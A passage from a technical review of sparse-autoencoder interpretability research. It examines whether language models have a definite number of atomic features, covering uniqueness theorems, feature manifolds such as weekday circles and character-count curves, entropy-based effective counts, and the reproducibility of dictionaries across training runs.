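An analyst who doesn't know m usually doesn't know k either. An alternative dictionary might have fewer atoms (a smaller m) but use more of them at once (a larger k). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a limit on this tradeoff in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

They start from a postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis that builds on the work of Garg and colleagues. There are M atoms of length one, and the vector for every text x is exactly

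f(x) = A·z(x)

where z(x) has at most K nonzero entries, none of them negative. The atoms must also satisfy a lower restricted isometry condition:

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

Here γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The condition means that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. The spark condition ensures that two different sparse codes never give the same activation, and this one also ensures that very different codes never give nearly the same activation. The three directions that Shi and colleagues place at 120 degrees fail this condition for K = 2, because they cancel out.

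*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also derives uniqueness from a restricted isometry condition, but first replaces the usual inner product, which defines lengths and angles, with one meant to correct shifts in the representations. The margin by which a dictionary meets the condition depends on which inner product is used.

Peng and colleagues call the features rich if every set of K atoms occurs with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces of the space of possible strengths can contain them all. For K = 2, this means every pair of atoms occurs in infinitely many proportions.

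Their first theorem compares the atomic dictionary with every other dictionary that describes the same vectors exactly and satisfies the isometry condition. If the features are rich, then:

- No rival manages with fewer than K active atoms.
- The only dictionary with M atoms and at most K active is the atomic one.
- Any rival with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K active on some text.

This gives the count a clear meaning. Suppose an analyst caps the number of active atoms and looks for the smallest exact dictionary. No exact dictionary exists if the cap is below K, and the smallest one has M atoms for every cap from K to 2K − 1. If K is 50, any cap from 50 to 99 gives the same count. The count would therefore be a property of the model and its inputs, not of the chosen sparsity, at least within that range.

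The proof pairs up the atoms of the two dictionaries. Let K′ be the rival's cap. By richness, any K true atoms lie in the span of K′ rival atoms, so together they involve at most K′ of them. By independence, any group of up to 2K true atoms involves at least as many rival atoms as the group has members. Peng and colleagues show that if K′ is below 2K, these two bounds allow every true atom to be assigned a rival atom of its own, so the rival has at least M atoms. They checked their theoretical results with Lean, a computer proof checker.

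For typical directions the trade is much worse than a factor of two. Another of their theorems covers almost every choice of M directions in d dimensions, with more atoms than dimensions in both dictionaries. A rival with M′ atoms then needs at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active atoms on some text. With 4,096 dimensions, saving a tenth of the atoms would require at least 411 active at once. Training may place directions in special positions, however, and the result would then not apply.

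Richness is a stronger assumption than the variety that Garfinkle and Hillar require. With 100,000 atoms and 50 active, there are more than 10¹⁸⁵ possible sets of active atoms to cover. No finite collection of texts is rich once K is at least 2, because finitely many strength vectors fit on finitely many lines. A large finite number of texts would be enough for any one rival, as 16 blue squares were above, but every set of K atoms would still have to occur, and many cannot. For example, if every labrador is a dog, no text activates the labrador atom without the dog atom. The first theorem therefore does not apply directly to hierarchical features, which are the most prone to splitting and absorption.

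### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

If M atoms exist, M is probably larger than the width of most trained dictionaries. According to Peng and colleagues' second result, the recovery principle, a dictionary with m atoms, where m is less than M, still contains some of the true atoms, starting with the most common. As m grows, the dictionary also recovers less common atoms, in order of frequency.

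For the dictionary to be unique, whenever one atom is active in the training data, any other atom must be absent with at least some minimum probability, since atoms that always occur together cannot be separated. The atoms' strengths must also vary over their whole range. The dictionary must use the right cap, K, and its reconstruction error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its width.

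Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms outside the m most common. The principle guarantees recovery of atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. "Recovery" means that some learned atom points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same texts.

The proof resembles the argument about blue squares. If the learned dictionary reconstructs combinations of a given set of K true atoms well, a single set of K learned atoms must span nearly the same space. When different sets of true atoms have only one atom in common, the corresponding learned sets also have only one in common, and that learned atom matches the true one.

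The guarantee is weak. Suppose the probabilities follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−α) and α above 1, and that M is much larger than m. T(m) then shrinks in proportion to m^(1−α), so the number of atoms covered grows only as

m^(1 − 1/α)

For α = 1.5, the number of guaranteed atoms is the cube root of the width, up to a constant factor, so doubling it takes eight times the width. At a width of 131,072, the cube root is about 51. But in the published proof, the constant C exceeds 32K·(8K)^(K−1), which is about 10¹⁵ for K = 8, so the theorem, taken literally, guarantees none of the atoms in this example.

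Trained autoencoders do far better in simulations. Peng and colleagues generated 512-dimensional data from 4,096 known atoms, with eight active at a time, and trained top-k autoencoders of several widths on it. With α = 1.6 and the correct k, about 94% to 96% of the latents in each dictionary had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every wider dictionary. This share fell when k was much too small.

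Setting k too high can also reduce feature recovery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 128 known features, in which a top-k autoencoder's recovery rate was 98.4% with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50.

### Parents and children

A third theorem extends the recovery principle to a simple hierarchy. Each family has a parent atom and two children, and whenever the parent is active, exactly one child is too. A sufficiently wide dictionary then has separate latents that fire when the parent and each child are present. Here the theorem guarantees only the firing patterns, because hierarchy leaves the directions partly undetermined. If a is the dog direction with strength u, and b is the labrador direction with strength v, then

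u·a + v·b = (u + λv)·a + v·(b − λa)

for any λ. When λ is positive, both strengths remain positive on the same texts as before, so the data cannot tell b from b − λa. The number of atoms is the same either way. A model could therefore have a definite number of features even though several lists of directions describe them equally well, which is weaker than the canonical units that Leask and colleagues looked for.

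A negative λ tilts the labrador atom towards the dog atom, as in absorption. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent. When labrador is much stronger than dog, the tilted dictionary would need a negative strength for the dog atom. In the earlier example of absorption, dog and labrador always had equal strength, so the tilt was possible. Whether parents in a real model can be separated from their children therefore depends partly on how their strengths vary.

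### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is correct, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different texts should share many latents, and large enough dictionaries should have latents for both parents and children.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, typically for search. The vectors from Google's gemini-embedding-2 have 3,072 entries, and those from Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b have 4,096. For each model, they trained top-k autoencoders of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million vectors. They set k to 32 for the four smallest widths, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two largest.

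The persistence test matches latents one to one between dictionaries and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A direction counts as persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary.

| Width | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

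About 70% of the directions at a width of 4,096 persist at every larger width up to 131,072. This counts against the view that larger dictionaries simply replace broad latents with narrower ones. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. But the number of persistent directions shows no sign of levelling off, so it gives no estimate of M.

A threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since a compound of two atoms can still pass it. A latent can also keep its direction while its firing pattern changes. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by the correlation of their activations, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at a width of 4,096. Most of the result therefore holds under a check that does not rely on directions.

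To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One collection held the datasets built from Wikipedia, and another held the rest. Two more came from splitting the same datasets at random, and the fifth was the full mixture. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across any two collections. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%.

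Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they depend heavily on the overall mix of texts. A clustering method might also find jazz and cheese in two large collections that both mention them. The overlap is good evidence that the latents are stable across data, but weaker evidence that they are indivisible.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, also predicts that different embedding models share features. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 latents, or about 8% of each dictionary, with closely correlated activations across the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries. Both dictionaries came from the same texts, so shared subject matter could explain some of this overlap.

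### The return of the parent

The third test used categories with known parents: words by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and organisms from kingdom down to genus. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the single latent that identified it best and scored it on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. The geographical test depended on input texts that asked which continent the city was in, because no dictionary reliably detected the continent from the city's name alone.

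In the Gemini dictionaries, a parent disappears and comes back for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words in each group that activated the latent for "a".

| Width | k | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with molecules, their term for learned directions that combine several atoms. With room for only one latent, the best choice is a blend that fires on the whole family. With a little more room, the dictionary does better with a latent for each pairing of parent and child, such as "a" plus "ab", so no single latent fires on all the words. With one more latent, the parent and each child can have their own. On this account, splitting is a stage between small dictionaries and sufficiently large ones.

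The table changes k along with the width, and k matters more. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in the smaller dictionaries as well, the dip disappeared, so the return of the parent is not clear evidence for the effect of width alone. Much of the splitting seems to come from allowing too few active latents, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 mixes features. However, at a width of 4,096, raising k also lowered the share of persistent directions, to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

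### Two objectives, two limits

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that an L1 dictionary of unlimited width splits until every ray of data has its own atom. This result and the recovery principle seem to conflict, but they can both be true because they concern different objectives.

Even when blue and square describe an activation perfectly, adding an atom for that exact mixture of the two lowers the loss under an L1 penalty, because it reduces the total strength.

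Peng and colleagues minimize only the reconstruction error, with at most K atoms active. Blue and square already give zero error with two active atoms, so adding a "blue square" atom cannot reduce it. Their isometry condition also rules out a dictionary that contains all three, because blue plus square minus the right multiple of "blue square" is zero.

Endless splitting under an L1 penalty is therefore no evidence against a true number of atoms, M. But using a top-k autoencoder does not make its width a measurement of M, because ordinary training does not enforce the isometry condition. An autoencoder wider than M could fill its spare latents with redundant mixtures of atoms without increasing its reconstruction error.

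### From a theorem to a count

The theorem that M is unique assumes the postulate, which the experiments support only indirectly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Their predictions are also loose. With α = 1.5, the guarantee at a width of 4,096 is of order 16 atoms, while nearly 3,000 directions persisted in each model. The theory did not predict a figure near 3,000, and a much lower one could also have been consistent with it. Some other structure in the data, such as topics common enough to attract a latent at any width, might produce the same persistence.

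Every published dictionary also leaves some error, and the first theorem doesn't rule out other dictionaries that are only approximately right. If an atom is active on one text in a billion, dropping it barely changes the average error but lowers the count by one. Garfinkle and Hillar allow error, but they limit it on every activation, and the limit depends on the unknown dictionary. With real activations, M could at best be the number of atoms needed to reach a stated accuracy.

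The cap K raises a similar problem. In the postulate, K is the largest number of atoms active on any text, so one unusually complicated document can raise it for the whole model. The recovery principle assumes that every text has exactly K active atoms. Real texts surely differ in how many features they contain, and nobody knows the right K for either embedding model.

Even a unique dictionary may be hard to find or recognise. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best possible solutions of a broad class of training objectives recover the true features. It also shows that these objectives have many spurious partial minima, where training can settle while the latents still mix features. Deciding whether a finished dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is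 fast in general.

Finally, the tests used vectors that summarise whole texts, not the token-by-token activations inside a model that generates text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on such activations next. The experiments on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B in the previous section did use them, but mostly with an L0 that may have been too low to meet the theory's conditions. A fairer test would train dictionaries of many widths on one layer of a text-generating model, repeat this for several values of k, and check whether the same broad latents persist.

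## Continuous features and effective counts

In the uniqueness theorems, each feature is a direction that is either absent or active at some strength. But a language model may represent a gradually changing quantity, such as the time of year or the position in a line of text, by moving the activation along a curve. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. A single curve can bend through several dimensions, and an autoencoder can place dozens of latents along it. The number of features then depends on whether one counts curves, dimensions or latents, even if everyone agrees about what the model represents.

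### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, sorted the latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small into 1,000 groups by the similarity of their directions. They looked at the part of each activation that a single group rebuilds. For one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. The months of the year and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles. The open model Mistral 7B has circles for days and months too.

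A two-dimensional shape could simply be two ordinary features seen together. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it in either of two ways:

- into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude
- into parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog

On this definition, the circle of weekdays is one feature with two dimensions. An activation would be a sparse sum of such features, so one could still count them. But the count would depend on the texts. In a corpus about Norway, where places further north also tend to lie further east, latitude and longitude are not independent and could count as one feature. Real data also never satisfy the definition exactly. Engels and colleagues replace it with two scores for how close a shape comes to splitting into simpler features, so counting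 features would require a cutoff on those scores.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The places between the days are also meaningful. Activations for "very early on Monday" lie closer to Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" lie closer to Tuesday.

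### One quantity, six dimensions, ten latents

The most detailed example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. Many texts have a fixed line width, and to predict a line break in them, a model must know how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged Haiku's early-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve.

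| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Quantities represented | 1 |
| Dimensions containing 95% of the variation along the curve | 6 |
| Latents that follow the count | 10 |
| Values of the count studied | 150 |

The ten latents come from a dictionary of 10 million, trained on several layers at once. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the activation lies between them.

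A curve is a sensible compromise for the model. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would require some activations to be far larger than others. Giving each position its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. Bending the line through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with activations of similar length. A linear readout still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so an analyst who tried only that would probably report a single direction.

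The curve affects what the model does. Removing its six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They think that both can be true but that the list of latents is needlessly complicated, and they call the extra effort a "complexity tax". That is a reason to count one curve rather than ten latents. But they found the curve only after seeing signs of it in the latents, and they could trace it because the number of characters is easy to measure. Nobody has a comparable scale for most concepts.

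### How common are feature manifolds?

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 groups of latents for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral 7B and found few clear cases apart from days, months and years. They could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

Later work has found more continuous features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) placed values of continuous concepts in template sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the activations for ages, temperatures, colours and years all formed smooth shapes. Moving an activation gradually from one value towards another also changed the model's answers gradually. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that open models, like Claude, have latents that respond to ranges of positions.

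These studies chose concepts likely to form curves, so they do not show what share of features are continuous. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a less selective method, with latents that can each describe a curved shape. In Qwen 3.5, the dominant concepts were often nearly straight, with curved structure around them. Five dimensions were enough for most latents of one type, but latents of another type consistently needed many, so the number of dimensions per feature also depended on the autoencoder's design.

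### How autoencoders cover a curve

Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius one. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at a time. Their strengths add up to 1.27 on average. Eight evenly spaced latents reduce the average to 1.05, and 24 reduce it to 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. Under an L1 penalty, extra latents therefore lower the loss without improving the reconstruction. This resembles ordinary feature splitting, except that a circle has no natural parts to split into. Turning all 24 latents by the same small angle gives an equally good dictionary.

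Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans all the manifold's dimensions and fires along its whole length. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold. In dilution, which lies between these, many latents overlap and no small set accounts for the whole shape. They prove that capture is possible for a shape in k dimensions if k atoms span those dimensions and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For the six-dimensional character curve, that limit is a very strict 0.09.

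On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, top-k autoencoders came closest to capture with about four latents active. Smaller values of k led to shattering and larger ones to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder, including Matryoshka dictionaries, on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Their best description of a manifold required far more latents than the manifold had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents that fire on years with the same last digit and others that carry information about the decade.

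One could try to count manifolds by grouping the latents and counting the groups. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate colours, days and temperatures, because latents on distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Grouping latents by whether they fire together or avoid firing together worked better. It also revealed a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, the comparison of methods used only three manifolds with three latents each, and some latents respond to several concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, and it cannot yet reliably count manifolds.

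### When one feature takes most of the latents

If a wider dictionary can always reduce its loss by covering a common manifold more finely, it may do so instead of finding rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this concern into a model of how an autoencoder divides its N latents among features. They assume that every latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

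p₁·L(n₁) + p₂·L(n₂) + p₃·L(n₃) + …

where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. Absorption violates the assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough to represent each one. The best dictionary then uses its N latents for the N most common features, so doubling N doubles the number of features found.

For continuous features, Michaud and colleagues use two power laws:

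pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

L(n) = n^−β

A large α means features quickly become rarer further down the list. A small β means the loss on each feature keeps falling slowly as the feature receives more latents.

At the best allocation, one more latent must help equally wherever it goes. It lowers the loss on feature i by about pᵢ·β·nᵢ^−(1+β), and setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

When β is below α, this falls so steeply that the common features keep a fixed share of all the latents, however wide the dictionary is. The rarest feature found has about one latent, so the number of features found grows as

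N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many features, and the most common feature takes up about 30% of the latents. When β is above α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, as it does for single directions.

A single manifold can have the same effect. In one simulation, only the most common feature was continuous, and α was 0.5. With β well below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found about 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all went to the one manifold. Counting latents would have overstated the number of features found by a factor of more than 30.

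### Does this happen in real models?

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because nobody knows α or β for a real model. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders, made for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α cannot hold for an endless list of features, because the expected number active on each token would be infinite. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies, since absorption, composition and the covering of manifolds all change how often latents fire. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, is that α lies between 0.07 and 0.34.

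The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. This is below every positive estimate of α, so features like these would take up most of the latents in a wide dictionary. But when the distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, so manifolds of this kind would take few latents. They may also be more realistic, because Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle varies in radius and is closer to a cone.

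The early stop probably comes from the encoder. A latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a fixed threshold. This threshold can confine a latent to a narrow arc of the circle if all activations have the same length, but if their lengths vary, it admits a wide arc for long activations and may exclude short ones. An ideal L1 dictionary without this restriction would still give every ray its own atom. Top-k encoders compare latents with one another, so an activation's length need not affect which latents fire. Michaud and colleagues did not test that design, so their reassuring result may not apply to it.

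If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, many latents in a trained dictionary would point in almost the same direction. Few latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders did. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined, those neighbours were dead. Only about ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million represented Claude's character count. These results are evidence against such extreme crowding in language models, but they cover few models and manifolds. In an autoencoder for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, however, a meaningful fraction of latents had a very close neighbour. Some of these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

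### Counting by share of activity

Bereska and colleagues propose a count that gives less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. It starts with each latent's share of all activity in a sample:

pᵢ = (total strength of latent i) / (total strength of all latents)

The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

If four latents are used equally, F is 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and F is about 2.6, which means activity is as concentrated as it would be with about 2.6 equally used latents. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate a habitat's effective number of species when a few species dominate.

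The formula belongs to a family of formulas that differ in how much weight they give rare items. For the same four shares, the version that ignores frequency gives 4, and one that gives common items more weight gives 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9. Bereska and colleagues choose entropy because of its role in data compression.

F measures how evenly a dictionary's activity is spread. They interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this cannot be literally right. A linear code needs four neurons to keep four independently varying features fully separate, even if one feature accounts for 70% of the activity.

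Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 small networks that each compress 20 features into five neurons. They calculated a reference value from each network's weights, then estimated the same value using an autoencoder with 40 latents. The two correlated at 0.94. This shows that the measure can rank networks by how many features they represent, but the absolute numbers could still be wrong despite the high correlation.

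Networks that reverse or sort short sequences give some evidence that the absolute number can be meaningful. The effective count was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed each network to fewer dimensions than its effective count, performance declined and then collapsed. These tasks involve little or no superposition, so the result may not extend to language models.

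The effective count also depends on the autoencoder. In the parity network described earlier, it levelled off with width only under a strong enough L1 penalty. Splitting a latent with share w into n equally used parts multiplies F by nʷ. In the example with four latents, splitting the largest in two raises F from 2.6 to 4.2, but splitting one of the others raises it only to 2.7. Covering a common manifold with more latents therefore inflates the effective count too. The coloured shapes still give 6 with one dictionary and 9 with the other, because each dictionary uses its atoms equally.

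F also isn't a count of concepts, because rare concepts add very little to it. If one latent has half of all activity and 1,000 others share the rest equally, F is about 63. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would hardly change F, however important it was. In the second layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, about 21,000 latents were active in one component. The paper's text gives an effective count of 5,600 for that component, but a chart caption gives 10,000.

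Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks analysed with the same settings. In one such comparison, they trained small networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, and the effective count fell by up to half.

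## Uncertainty over dictionaries of the same size

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice at the same width can produce two different dictionaries. If they reconstruct the activations equally well, the data and the loss only partly determine the list of features, and an analyst can't simply treat either dictionary as the answer for that width.

### Training the same autoencoder again

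In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two runs requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

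After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each of those runs, only about 1% would have had no counterpart. Some latents must therefore recur reliably while others hardly ever do.

Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where it fired with 87% accuracy. Yet its cosine similarity to its paired latent in the other run was only 0.10. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same latent.

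In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence for each latent separately. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs, but few latents were close to this average. About 52% were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

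### Why estimates of agreement differ

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a much higher consistency of 0.80 for top-k autoencoders on language-model activations. They argue that researchers can achieve high consistency with a suitable architecture and should measure it routinely.

Their figure is an average similarity between matched atoms, whereas Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents above a threshold. An average cosine of 0.8 could mean that every atom is 37 degrees from its match, or that 60% match exactly and the rest have a cosine of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, all atoms would count as shared in the first case and 60% in the second.

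The choice of measure does not explain the whole gap. In the 2026 version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose give an average similarity of 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in both pairings and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average was below 0.72. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour gave nearly the same results, both in their paper and in that of Gerasimov and colleagues, so the pairing method matters little.

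Width probably explains some of the rest, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used only 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and measured an average similarity of 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' figure. They also found that stability depends heavily on the details of training. For top-k autoencoders on DINOv2, an image model, they measured 0.84, whereas Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured about 0.5 with essentially the same formula.

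The latents a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match. With 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the latents would stay the same with more data.

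The type of autoencoder also makes a large difference, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 show.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionaries were the most reproducible but had the worst reconstruction. Among top-k dictionaries, allowing fewer active latents made the results more stable. This doesn't justify a low k, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix features, and every run can make the same mistake. In the coloured-shapes example, the nine-atom dictionary has the lower L1 loss, so repeated runs could all find nine atoms even if the network used six features.

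### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they fire. The share of latents that were unstable fell with more training, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

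Although these latents rarely recurred individually, together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. The same ambiguity affects the circle in the previous section, where turning all 24 latents by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary.

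The synthetic data had exactly 20 features in that plane, so latents can be unstable even when there is a true number of features. Still, an analyst would have better grounds for reporting the plane than any one direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable latents in language models arise this way.

### Two sources of disagreement

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs on different amounts of data converge to the same encoder and decoder directions under four conditions:

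- Both runs minimise the same loss, with the same architecture and weighting of the data.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations as the samples grow.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
- All the solutions with the lowest possible loss have the same directions, apart from their order.

If two runs with the same settings and plenty of data still produce different dictionaries, the third or fourth condition has probably failed. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that both can fail even when the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Its proofs use an approximate loss in which features occur one at a time.

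The fourth condition can fail when the autoencoder has more latents than there are features. The true features then give an error close to zero, but so do other dictionaries, including some in which no latent matches any true feature.

The third condition can fail because of spurious partial minima, where no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other latent never fires. The slope of the loss is zero there, so ordinary gradient descent makes no further progress, although a dictionary with one latent per feature would have no error.

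Tang and colleagues prove that such a point exists for every way of grouping features under latents that an encoder can implement, as long as at least one latent covers several features. Ten perpendicular features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, only one of which keeps all ten separate. Training can escape from some of these points with a step that changes the encoder and decoder together. They also found that restarting dead latents during training on Llama 3.1 8B lowered the final loss.

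### Stable atoms, unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability in a way that analysts can test without knowing the true features. Take two runs with unlimited data. Let D and D′ be their dictionaries, and let f(x) and f′(x) be the strengths that their encoders assign to an activation x. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if there is some reordering Π, possibly with changes of sign, for which

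‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x

and both error terms are small. An autoencoder could meet this definition and still learn the wrong features. But if different runs give very different answers, at most one of them can be close to the truth.

The first line requires the same atoms and the second requires the same codes, meaning the same strengths on each activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that the first does not guarantee the second. Their proof uses a dictionary with four atoms in one plane. Suppose these are blue, square and two blends:

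blend 1 = (blue + ½·square)/1.118

blend 2 = (½·blue + square)/1.118

The activation blue + square is the sum of the first two atoms, each at strength 1, and also the sum of the two blends, each at strength 0.745. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two atoms, so two runs could learn this same dictionary and activate different atoms on every blue square.

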